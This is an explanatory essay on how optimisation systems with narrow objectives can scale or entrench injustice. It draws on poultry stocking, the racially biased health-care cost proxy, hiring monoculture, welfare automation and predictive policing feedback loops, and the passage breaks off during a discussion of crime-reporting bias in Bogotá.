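# Optimisation and Social Injustice: Farming, Criminal Justice and What Oversight Can Do

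## What does it mean to optimise without moral constraints?

Optimisation means searching a decision-maker's options for the one that scores best on a stated goal. One large branch, linear programming, became prominent during the Second World War. Mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union were then looking for the best large-scale plans that a limited budget would allow, for tasks from producing wood to allocating air forces (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, 2023). Engineers now use the same kind of mathematics to fit machine-learning models to data, and companies use it to route lorries and plan staffing.

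To optimise without moral constraints is to run such a search with nothing in place to exclude an option because it wrongs someone. The people involved need not be cruel. Often the harm is missing from the calculation, so it cannot change the result.

### The parts of an optimisation problem

An *optimisation system* is any procedure, software or not, that repeatedly selects the option scoring best on a stated goal. Its *objective* is the quantity used as the score, such as profit per barn or rearrests avoided. A *constraint* is a limit the system may not cross, such as a budget, however much crossing it would improve the score. When nobody can measure what matters, the designer uses a *proxy*, a measurable substitute, as when a police force counts arrests instead of crimes. In mathematical terms, the system picks the x that makes the objective f(x) as large as possible (or as small as possible,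 if f is a cost) from the set X of options that the constraints permit.

Optimisation does not require a computer. A poultry breeder runs an optimisation system by scoring birds on growth and feed use, breeding from the top scorers and repeating the process with their chicks. The search takes generations, and the options are live animals.

Management targets fit the pattern too. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) gives the deliberately small example of a company that wants its staff to lose less time at the water cooler. The company gives each employee one time slot, limits the number of people per slot, and picks the schedule with the least total delay. Staff also go to the water cooler to talk, but the formula has no term for conversation, so separating every pair of friends does not worsen a schedule's score.

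The schedule is efficient all the same. Efficiency means getting more of the objective out of the same resources, so a process is only ever efficient *at* something, and its costs may land on people who appear nowhere in the sum. Economists call such costs externalities. Nokhiz and colleagues write the corrected problem as

f(x) = internal cost + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x),

to be made as small as possible, where E⁻ and E⁺ are the costs and benefits to outsiders, and γ and δ are weights that somebody has to choose. Leaving outsiders out amounts to setting both weights to zero. E⁻ can then be a scratch or a catastrophe, and the ranking of the options comes out the same.

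Adding a harm to the formula does not settle how much it will count. To repair the water-cooler schedule, Nokhiz and colleagues add a term for conversation, but they mainly consider benefits to the company, such as new ideas. A chat that helped only the employees could still count for nothing.

Optimisation can reduce a harm that its objective omits if reducing that harm also serves the objective. A chicken that dies before slaughter earns the farmer nothing, so a farmer who maximises profit has a reason to prevent deaths, but no such reason to prevent pain that doesn't affect weight gain. Optimising for profit can therefore improve or worsen the welfare of those the objective leaves out, but only as a by-product, and nothing in the procedure corrects a decline.

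A more powerful search does not repair the objective either. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) gives the example of social media platforms, which optimise for clicks, shares and time on the site. If outrage raises those figures, a better optimiser will find content that provokes outrage sooner. Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would look after affected parties anyway, because long-run consequences affect whether it reaches its goal. That seems right for harms that eventually damage the goal, but it gives the system no reason to prevent other harms. Chang answers more generally that, as long as the objective stays fixed, extra optimising power does not give a system the authority to question it.

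### Value judgements in the set-up

Someone has to formulate an optimisation problem before anyone can solve it, and Laufer and colleagues find moral choices at each stage of the formulation. Choosing the objective means deciding which goals count and how much of one is worth giving up for another. Choosing the decision variable, the thing the decision-maker can adjust, means assuming who is in control without asking whether they ought to be. For example, a model that sets a regulatory fine may treat the fine as a single number and leave out all the deliberation that normally produces it. Choosing constraints means specifying what is scarce and what is off limits.

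The choice of what to measure can also introduce injustice. Laufer and colleagues cite a health-care algorithm, applied to some 200 million Americans a year, whose designers used predicted costs as a proxy for patients' needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their past spending understated how ill they were. The scores therefore steered fewer of them towards extra help, which would have been unjust even if the algorithm had predicted costs perfectly.

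Their simplest case of omission is a maker of custom shirts that minimises the cost of its cloth. The formula recommends a new factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was deliberate if the designer knew about the conditions and careless if not. The mathematics is the same either way, so an outsider who wants to assign blame has to look at emails, contracts and meetings rather than the model.

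This is also why calling a decision "optimal" is a poor defence of it. Changing "maximise" to "minimise" makes the worst available plan the optimal one. Laufer and colleagues point out that any decision is the optimum of some problem if the set of permitted decisions is narrow enough. Being optimal counts morally in a decision's favour only once a person has defended the objective and the limits.

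### Injustice, with and without a culprit

An injustice is a harm or disadvantage that others owed it to the victim to prevent or not to cause. In the familiar kind, someone is at fault, such as a landlord who turns a tenant away because of her race. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) described another kind through the story of Sandy, a single mother of two. A developer has bought Sandy's apartment building to convert it into condominiums. She works in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day on buses. She finds almost nothing affordable near her job, so she puts her savings into a car and settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive away. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which is ordinary practice among landlords. She no longer has the money and faces homelessness.

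Everyone in Sandy's story follows the rules, and the agent who helps her search goes out of his way for her. Young calls the outcome a *structural injustice*, a harm that results from social processes involving many people, where nobody can trace any part of the harm to a particular person's act. Anyone could have predicted that some people would end up in Sandy's position in a city with that housing market, so the outcome is not bad luck either.

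Sandy's story is easy to describe in terms of objectives. The deposit rule protects the landlord against unpaid rent, and the conversion raises the developer's return. Each may be a sensible way to meet its objective, but neither objective includes Sandy's need for a home.

Philosophers disagree about the extent to which structural injustice lacks a culprit. Estlund (2020) points out that an injustice without bigotry could still result from wrongful conduct. In Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), McKeown distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice. It is "pure" if nobody intended or could foresee it and nobody has the power to remedy it, "avoidable" if powerful agents could foresee and remedy it but fail to, and "deliberate" if powerful agents keep it going because they benefit. Her division suits optimisation systems well because a firm can move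 from one category to another without changing its formula. The shirt maker's omission, for example, is no longer careless once someone shows the firm a report on the factory.

Young was writing about people. Calling the treatment of a farmed chicken unjust also assumes that animals have claims on us, which some readers will reject. A common argument is that farmed animals have no complaint because they owe their existence to farming. The American philosopher Robert Nozick answers it in *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, with the example of a couple who have an extra child only in order to kill it at the age of three. The child would not otherwise have existed, but this plainly does not make it permissible to kill the child. Nozick allows that animals' claims may weigh less than people's, but breeding animals for a purpose does not cancel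 those claims.

An optimisation system can make an existing injustice worse in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can *scale* the injustice, so that it reaches more individuals, or *entrench* it, so that it lasts longer or becomes harder to reverse. If software spreads the three-month deposit to a thousand more buildings and the city bans the practice a year later, the injustice has scaled without becoming entrenched. A motorway that cuts one poor district off from its jobs may harm the same few thousand people for fifty years, which is entrenchment without scaling. Structures tend to last, according to Young, because past decisions shape roads and buildings, as well as people's habits and expectations, and these become the fixed conditions under which the next person chooses.

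### Weighing a harm and forbidding it

A designer can bring a neglected harm into an optimisation problem in two basic ways. One is to give the harm a weight and subtract it from the objective, so that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. The other is to set a limit on the harm as a constraint, which no gain elsewhere can justify exceeding.

Nozick calls a moral limit of the second sort a *side constraint*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains how strict he meant it to be. If A can stop W from murdering three people only by killing an innocent fourth, A may not do it. The constraint limits A's own actions, whereas a requirement to reduce the total number of murders would be one more objective. Nozick's reason is that people live separate lives. One person may accept pain now for a greater benefit to herself later, but when one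 person suffers for another's benefit, no larger being gains overall. He left open whether a constraint may be broken to avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror". A later chapter on his theory, *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), criticises an illicit slide from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons could indeed support a strong presumption against trade-offs without supporting an absolute ban.

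Nozick considered the rule "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which weighs animals' suffering against benefits but forbids sacrificing a person. He thought it gave animals too little protection. If people always gain far more from using an animal than the animal loses, the weighing will nearly always go against the animal. He also doubted that felt experience was the only thing to weigh, and asked whether it would be acceptable to breed natural slaves who were content with their lives.

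Constraints also have a weakness, because the best-scoring option tends to sit right on the limit, as Laufer and colleagues observe. A developer who wants profit but must include some rent-stabilised flats will include only the minimum, having no reason under the rule to include more. The same holds for fairness limits in software. Making the moral value the objective changes the result. A city can hire transport firms that maximise profit while providing a required level of service in poor districts, or it can run an agency that maximises access within a budget. Both arrangements account for access and money, but they can produce very different bus networks. Not every value can be the objective, though, since a car designed only for safety would never move.

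### Birds per square metre

An invented example shows how the two methods come apart. A farmer chooses d, the number of birds per square metre of barn, and earns a profit per square metre of

2d − 0.05d².

Each bird brings in 2, and the squared term is the cost of crowding, which grows faster than the number of birds. One more bird adds roughly 2 − 0.1d to profit. This gain falls to zero at d = 20, so 20 is the optimum.

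If a regulator charges a welfare penalty of 0.5 per bird, each bird is worth 1.5 to the farmer instead of 2, and the optimum falls to 15. Under a legal cap of 12, the farmer stocks exactly 12, since profit is still rising there. (Actual stocking rules are more complicated.) New technology, such as better ventilation, might then cut the crowding term to 0.04d².

| Rule | Birds before | Profit before | Birds after | Profit after |
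|---|---|---|---|---|
| No welfare rule | 20 | 20.00 | 25 | 25.00 |
| Penalty of 0.5 per bird | 15 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 23.44 |
| Cap of 12 | 12 | 16.80 | 12 | 18.24 |

*Birds and profit are per square metre; profit is before the farmer pays any penalty.*

The penalty is unchanged, but the farmer now keeps a quarter more birds in the same space. With a penalty p and a crowding coefficient c, the optimum is (2 − p)/2c, so any fall in c raises it. The technology plays the same role as greedy human appetites in Nozick's objection to the split rule, because it increases the human gain at the birds' expense. To hold density at 15, the regulator would have to notice the change and raise the penalty to 0.8, whereas the cap needs no adjustment.

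A defender of weighing can accept all this. If 0.5 correctly measures how much crowding harms a bird, the extra birds are worth more than the harm they suffer, and 18.75 is the right answer. Arithmetic alone doesn't settle whether that view or Nozick's is correct. It shows only that when harm is weighed against profit, the harm grows as causing it becomes more profitable, unless a binding cap limits it.

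The cap also has drawbacks. It reduced the farmer's maximum profit by 3.20 per square metre before the new technology and reduces it by 6.76 afterwards, so farmers have about twice the financial incentive to lobby for its repeal. If crowding instead cost more, at 0.1d², the unregulated optimum would drop to 10 and the cap would have no effect, while the penalty would still reduce density to 7.5.

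The example also assumes that the harm per bird is the same at every density, though crowding presumably makes each bird worse off, and that the technology helps the farmer without helping the birds. If better ventilation also eased their discomfort, the right penalty would be lower and a cap of 12 might be too strict. The example further assumes that someone enforces the cap and had good reasons for choosing 12. Finally, the cap limits the number of birds per square metre, not the total number of birds. A capped barn earns 18.24 per square metre, more than it did before, so the farmer may well build another one.

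## How can an efficient system enlarge or prolong an injustice?

Efficiency most obviously enlarges a harm by making production cheaper, but it can also do so when activity does not grow. A proxy may carry an old disadvantage into new decisions. One piece of software may replace many people who would each have made different mistakes. Officials may lose the power to make exceptions, and victims may find no one accountable for the outcome. Each of these mechanisms depends on conditions that do not always hold.

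### Past spending as a measure of need

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product with access to its inner workings. Laufer and colleagues cite this algorithm as an example of a bad proxy, though the figure of 200 million people a year is an industry estimate for all tools of this type.

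The researchers had the software's inputs, predictions and objective, along with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used one year's insurance claims to predict what each patient would cost the next year. It did not use race as an input. The health system automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

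At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But the score predicted spending similarly well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have passed the software.

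Spending did not reflect illness equally for Black and White patients. The average Black patient had 58% more active conditions than the average White patient but cost only 12% more. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues consider other explanations, such as the difficulty of travelling to a clinic or taking time off work, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of medicine.

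If a hospital treats a patient's low predicted cost as a sign of good health, it gives the place in its care programme to someone else. The patient may then go on using less primary care, which would keep her later scores low. This would create a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it next learns from.

To measure the size of the bias, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In this simulation, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted, the gains were smaller but still large.

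| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group, which still accounted for a large part of total spending. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

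A proxy causes this kind of harm only if its error differs between groups. If barriers to care had lowered everyone's spending in the same proportion, ranking patients by cost would have favoured neither group.

Developments since then have been mixed. In October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth, the parent company of the developer Optum, to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. A federal regulation of 2024, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, now bans health providers from discriminating through such tools. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services confirmed that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against racial discrimination after a court struck down other parts. The regulation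 also requires providers to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. The software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might fall under that duty because it used age and sex, but not because of its racial bias. According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, researchers at the US veterans' health service also found racial bias in two predictive models that did not use race.

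In a survey by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 57% checked all or most of their models for bias, up from 44% a year earlier. But Bacaj (2026), an executive at a company that sells care management, still recommends projected cost as a "practical proxy for clinical severity" in an opinion piece, *Finding the Right Five Percent*. She argues that machine learning now predicts cost better, but better predictions do not address the problem that the 2019 study found with this proxy.

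### The same mistake everywhere

In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes the case of Kyle Behm, a student who had taken time off for treatment of bipolar disorder. He applied for a part-time job at a supermarket and failed its personality test. A manager who disliked Behm could have kept him out of only that job, but other large employers used similar tests, and he was unsuccessful with them too. His father, a lawyer, notified seven companies that he intended to sue.

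Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in ten. Either way, good applicants receive an average of one wrongful rejection each. With independent employers, about 65% of them are wrongly rejected at least once, and practically all of those succeed somewhere else. With a shared model, 10% are wrongly rejected by all ten employers, while the rest are never wrongly rejected.

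A little variety is enough to prevent most of this. If nine employers share the model and the tenth judges applicants independently, the proportion of applicants whom all ten reject falls from 10% to 1%.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary rejection need not wrong anyone, since people often meet arbitrary managers and apply elsewhere, but that it becomes a wrong when the same arbitrary judgement shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. A model can do this to particular individuals even when it meets the usual standards of fairness between groups. One remedy they discuss is to add some randomness to the decisions, which would spread the mistakes across more people.

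Monoculture can be bad for employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that hire in turn from the same pool. If both use the same ranking, the second firm takes the next name on the list. If each firm makes its own assessment, the second firm's choice brings in new information about the remaining candidates. An algorithm may be more accurate than either firm's own assessment, so that each firm does better by adopting it whatever the other does, yet the two firms together can end up with weaker hires than if both had relied on their own judgement. This holds only for some levels of accuracy, and not when the shared ranking is perfect, because a second assessment could not improve on it.

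*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This is reassuring about the total loss, but Creel and Hellman are concerned with who bears the mistakes. In the example of the ten employers, the total does not change.

Some evidence suggests that shared software concentrates failures. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) trained models on standard datasets for studying fairness and counted how often every model failed the same person. Sharing training data reliably made such failures more common than chance would predict. Results were mixed when the models shared a base that developers had adapted for different tasks, because the method of adaptation made a large difference. Sharing a vendor therefore doesn't guarantee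 that two firms will make identical mistakes, and they may make the same mistakes with different vendors if those vendors trained their models on the same data.

The comparison with independent employers also makes human decisions look better than they are. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites an audit study in which 34% of White applicants and 14% of equally qualified Black applicants got a call back. At those rates, a Black applicant who tried ten firms would have about a 22% chance of hearing from none of them, against less than 2% for a White applicant, even if each firm decided independently. A prejudice shared by employers can exclude people as thoroughly as shared software, so monoculture makes exclusion worse only to the extent that the people it replaces disagreed with one another.

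### Officials who can no longer make exceptions

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how Indiana began in 2006 to move applications for food stamps, cash benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to a website and privately run call centres. Caseworkers had previously looked after particular families. After the change, whoever was free took the next task, and a missing document could count as a failure to cooperate. Omega Young missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, and she lost her Medicaid. The state restored her benefits the day after she died. Over three years Indiana denied more than a million applications, 54% more than in the previous three, though a recession may explain part of the rise.

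A rule written in advance will fit some cases badly. An official who knows the applicant can notice this and wait a week or ask a supervisor for an exception. Automation prevents this if the decision is complete before anyone who knows the applicant sees it. The organisation also hears fewer complaints from its own staff, so a bad rule may last longer. When an unjust policy needs thousands of people to carry it out, each of them has a chance to refuse, but when software carries it out, only the people who run the software need to agree. O'Neil adds that the loss is unequal, because wealthy people more often deal with a person and poor people with a machine.

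Organisations often present the loss of discretion as a benefit. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that the Dutch government, for example, defended a system that scored parents for childcare benefit fraud by saying it replaced subjective judgement. The system led to false accusations against tens of thousands of families.

The defence is sometimes reasonable, because officials can also use their discretion against people. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers decided for themselves whom to frisk for weapons. They frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians about 15 percentage points more often than White pedestrians with the same estimated likelihood of being armed. The gap remained large even when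 the researchers allowed for substantial errors in those estimates. Taking discretion away from such officers could reduce an injustice if the system that replaced their judgement did not learn from their past choices.

Well-meaning professionals may not use their discretion enough to make a difference. Doctors made most of the final enrolment decisions in the care management programme, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, whereas choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have made it 26.9%. Taking the decisions away from these doctors would therefore have done Black patients little harm. Removing human discretion through automation does most harm where officials have relevant information that the software lacks, care about the person affected, and regularly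 act on both.

### Who has to answer for the result

If a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant knows whom to blame. When software is involved, the vendor can say that it only supplies predictions, the agency can say that it bought a standard product, and the employee can say that she followed the score, and all three may be telling the truth.

The care management software shows how reasonable such a system can look. Its manufacturer set out to predict costs and did so accurately. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had compared ten widely used tools by the same standard. Hospitals were buying what the industry regarded as good practice, and the doctors were busy. The result resembles Young's structural injustice, in which everybody follows accepted rules. But it became what McKeown calls an avoidable structural injustice no later than the day the manufacturer confirmed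 the findings, because the manufacturer then knew about the harm and could reduce it.

Blaming the software makes matters worse. Amazon trained a recruiting tool on its past hiring decisions. The tool favoured men, and Amazon abandoned it. Logg (2019) objects in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* that people were outraged at the algorithm but not at the managers whose decisions it had copied. Scrapping the tool did nothing about those managers. The public may also be more forgiving of machines. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* cites research in which sexist decisions by a recruitment algorithm made people less angry than the same decisions by human resources staff. People who are less angry probably put less pressure on organisations to correct the injustice.

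Victims have the hardest time proving an injustice. O'Sullivan points out that a rejected job applicant rarely sees the score that ruled her out, let alone the training data, so she has to prove her case with less information than any other party.

Sharing responsibility can catch more errors than relying on a single reviewer. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI made several bodies accountable for evaluating it, and they compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors check the same models in turn. Sharing fails when each body can assume that another will act, and it works best if one of them has the duty and the power to withdraw the tool.

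### Is software easier to correct than people?

In the main reply to these worries, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. People accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons, and often don't know them. A court cannot rerun a manager's decision with a different name on the application. With software, an investigator can alter one feature of an applicant and see whether the score changes. She can also find out which data the designers used and what objective they chose.

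This allows her to divide up a gap between two groups. Let f be the quality that matters, such as productivity, and g the measure the designer chose to stand for it, such as a supervisor's rating. Let h be the best possible prediction of g from the recorded inputs, and t the prediction that the trained model actually makes. If D means the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's, then

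D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)].

The terms on the right cancel, so the equation is true of any model. It is useful because each term has a different remedy. Suppose a model scores one group 13 points higher than another. If real productivity differs by 5 points because of unequal schooling, and supervisors' ratings differ by 12, then the choice of ratings adds 7 points and the inputs and training together add 1. The employer should look for a better measure than ratings. Removing the 5 points caused by unequal schooling would take better schools, since no change to the software can do it.

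Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that if teachers write weaker references for Black pupils than the pupils' later results justify, a model can correct for this only if it takes race into account. They also expect software to make trade-offs explicit. An employer comparing two models may learn that one raises productivity by 1% but reduces minority hiring by 10%, and must then decide whether the gain is worth it.

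Correction can be quicker as well. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the care management study and the legal argument, had earlier sent employers fictitious résumés under Black-sounding and White-sounding names. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), his article in The New York Times, compares the résumé study with the care management study. The résumé study found bias on average but could not establish which firms were at fault, and changing the minds of thousands of recruiters is slow. By the time he wrote the article, his team and the manufacturer of the health software had each built a prototype fix. Because its users share the same software, a biased program may spread an injustice further than any individual could, but a correction can also reach every user, so the injustice may be less entrenched.

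All of this depends on access to the algorithm and its data. Kleinberg and colleagues say that companies must store an algorithm's training data and other components and let others examine them, and that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as unusual, because most large-scale algorithms are proprietary. They also had medical records to check the proxy against. An investigator who has only supervisors' ratings cannot calculate D(g) − D(f), because nobody has recorded f.

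Human decisions can leave records too. Jung and colleagues could measure the bias of human officers because New York made police fill in a standard form after every stop. The researchers also warn that any algorithm that does not use race will tend to pass the usual statistical test, which checks whether race affected a decision when all other factors are equal. An organisation could therefore become harder to hold to account by replacing well-documented officials with secret software.

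The optimists are right about a system whose owner keeps records, lets outsiders test it and has a reason to act on what they find, while O'Neil and Eubanks are right about one whose owner keeps it secret and profits from the result, or whose victims have no power to demand a change. Many systems could do good or harm. Kleinberg and colleagues conjecture that better predictions of who will pay the rent might let landlords drop the large deposits that keep poor tenants out. That would have helped Sandy, the mother in Young's story, who could not raise three months' rent. But if every landlord in her city bought the same prediction and it wrongly marked her as a risk, she would have nowhere left to apply.

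## Does predictive policing keep sending police to the same places?

Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crime to choose where officers patrol next. The aim is to prevent as much crime as possible with a limited number of officers. The records are a proxy for actual crime, because they include a crime only if somebody reports it or an officer comes across it. If patrols produce the records that direct later patrols, police could keep being sent to a neighbourhood mainly because they were already there. How far this happens depends on how much of the data comes from patrols.

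### How the software picks a street

PredPol was one of the first products of this kind and reportedly the most widely used, according to The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, adapted it from an algorithm for predicting earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011. Like an earthquake, a burglary raises the risk of another nearby for a while, because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded.

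Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the version that police tried in Los Angeles. It divides the city into squares 150 metres wide. The expected rate of crime in square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the earlier crimes in that square, which happened at times tᵢ. The background rate μₙ comes from the past 365 days of records. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is the speed at which the extra risk fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.02 expected crimes per day at first and about 0.007 ten days later. The software recalculated the rates every morning and marked the 20 highest-scoring squares in each police division, and officers were supposed to visit them whenever they had time.

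Nothing in the formula refers to race or income, and PredPol's makers argued that this ruled out civil rights violations. But the care management software that favoured White patients did not use race either, so leaving it out is little protection against bias. The choice of which crimes to count matters more. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes *reported incidents*, which residents bring to the police, from *discovered incidents*, which officers find on patrol. Residents can report a burglary on a street that no officer has visited for months, but officers can discover a drug deal only where they patrol.

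### A feedback loop in an urn

Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer who covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls that stand for past crime records, red for A and black for B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that the officer finds crime at its true rate in both areas.

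Suppose only discovered incidents count and the two areas have equal crime rates. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a random value, which follows a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, from all patrols in A to none. On average, the final split equals the starting one. If police begin with 300 records from A and 100 from B because they used to patrol A more, A will keep receiving roughly 75% of patrols indefinitely, even though it has no more crime than B. A longer history makes this outcome more certain, because each new ball changes the proportions less.

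Now let an officer's visit turn up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. If a proportion x of the balls is red, the chance of adding a red ball is 0.10x and the chance of adding a black one is 0.11(1 − x). The expected red share of new balls is therefore

0.10x / [0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)],

which is smaller than x unless x is 0 or 1. When half the balls are red, only 47.6% of the new ones are. The red share falls, so the officer visits A less and finds less there, and the share falls again. In the long run every patrol goes to B, although 47.6% of the crime is in A.

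The loop can take centuries to skew patrols heavily. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and police make one visit a day, B would get twice as many patrols as A after about 800 years, ignoring chance. The loop works faster when police record many incidents a day and old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn for two districts of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the busier district, although it had 56.7% of the two districts' estimated drug crime.

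### When residents report crimes too

Reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas, wherever the officer goes. Let w_r be the weight of reported incidents in the data and w_d the weight of discovered ones, with the two adding up to 1. If residents report crime at its true rate, A's share of patrols settles at

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ].

Here, s is A's proportionate share, λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B), and κ = w_r(λ_A + λ_B) / [w_d(λ_B − λ_A)]. A large κ means reports outweigh the difference in what officers discover. With rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights, κ is 21 and A receives 46.4% of patrols.

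| Weight of reported incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasise that reports cannot remove the distortion entirely, but at half weight the distortion here is only about one percentage point. For the two Oakland districts, the same formula gives the busier one 59.9% of patrols instead of 56.7%. The loop looks like a serious danger for offences that police mostly find by looking for them, such as drug possession. For burglary it is probably a minor one, as long as residents of different areas are equally likely to call the police.

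The proposed correction is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover, while keeping all those reported to them. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the police keep each incident discovered in A with a probability of 10% and each one discovered in B with a probability of 90%. A then contributes records of discovered incidents at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A and B at 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B, so the patrol frequencies cancel. When Ensign and colleagues filtered PredPol's inputs this way, without changing the algorithm, its simulated patrols fluctuated around the proportionate share.

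This depends on the urn model's assumptions that patrols never deter anyone and that officers are equally observant everywhere. If officers search people more aggressively in area A, discarding records according to how often an area is patrolled will leave that bias in the data. The model also treats patrolling in proportion to crime as the ideal. PredPol instead sends extra patrols only to the 20 highest-scoring squares, so a small difference in score can decide whether a street gets any.

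### Simulations of three cities

In 2010, Oakland police made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard as in other parts of the city. Most residents of those two areas were poor and not White. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used a national health survey and a synthetic population, and estimated that drug users lived all over the city. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police drug records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

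That first result comes from the old records alone. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crime recorded wherever the algorithm directed patrols and fed the extra crimes back to the algorithm. The gap between its predictions for the targeted squares and those for the rest of the city then kept growing.

PredPol replied that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum responds that she and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent check on it, and that their data included reports that led to no arrest. She adds that any records will have some bias, because of where police patrol or what residents tend to report. She is right that biased records lead to biased predictions, but the assumed 20% increase in recorded crime in patrolled areas is much more plausible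 for drug possession than for burglary, which the victim usually notices without help from the police.

Bias in residents' reports can be large even without a feedback loop. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts. The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, removed the unreported crimes, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime.

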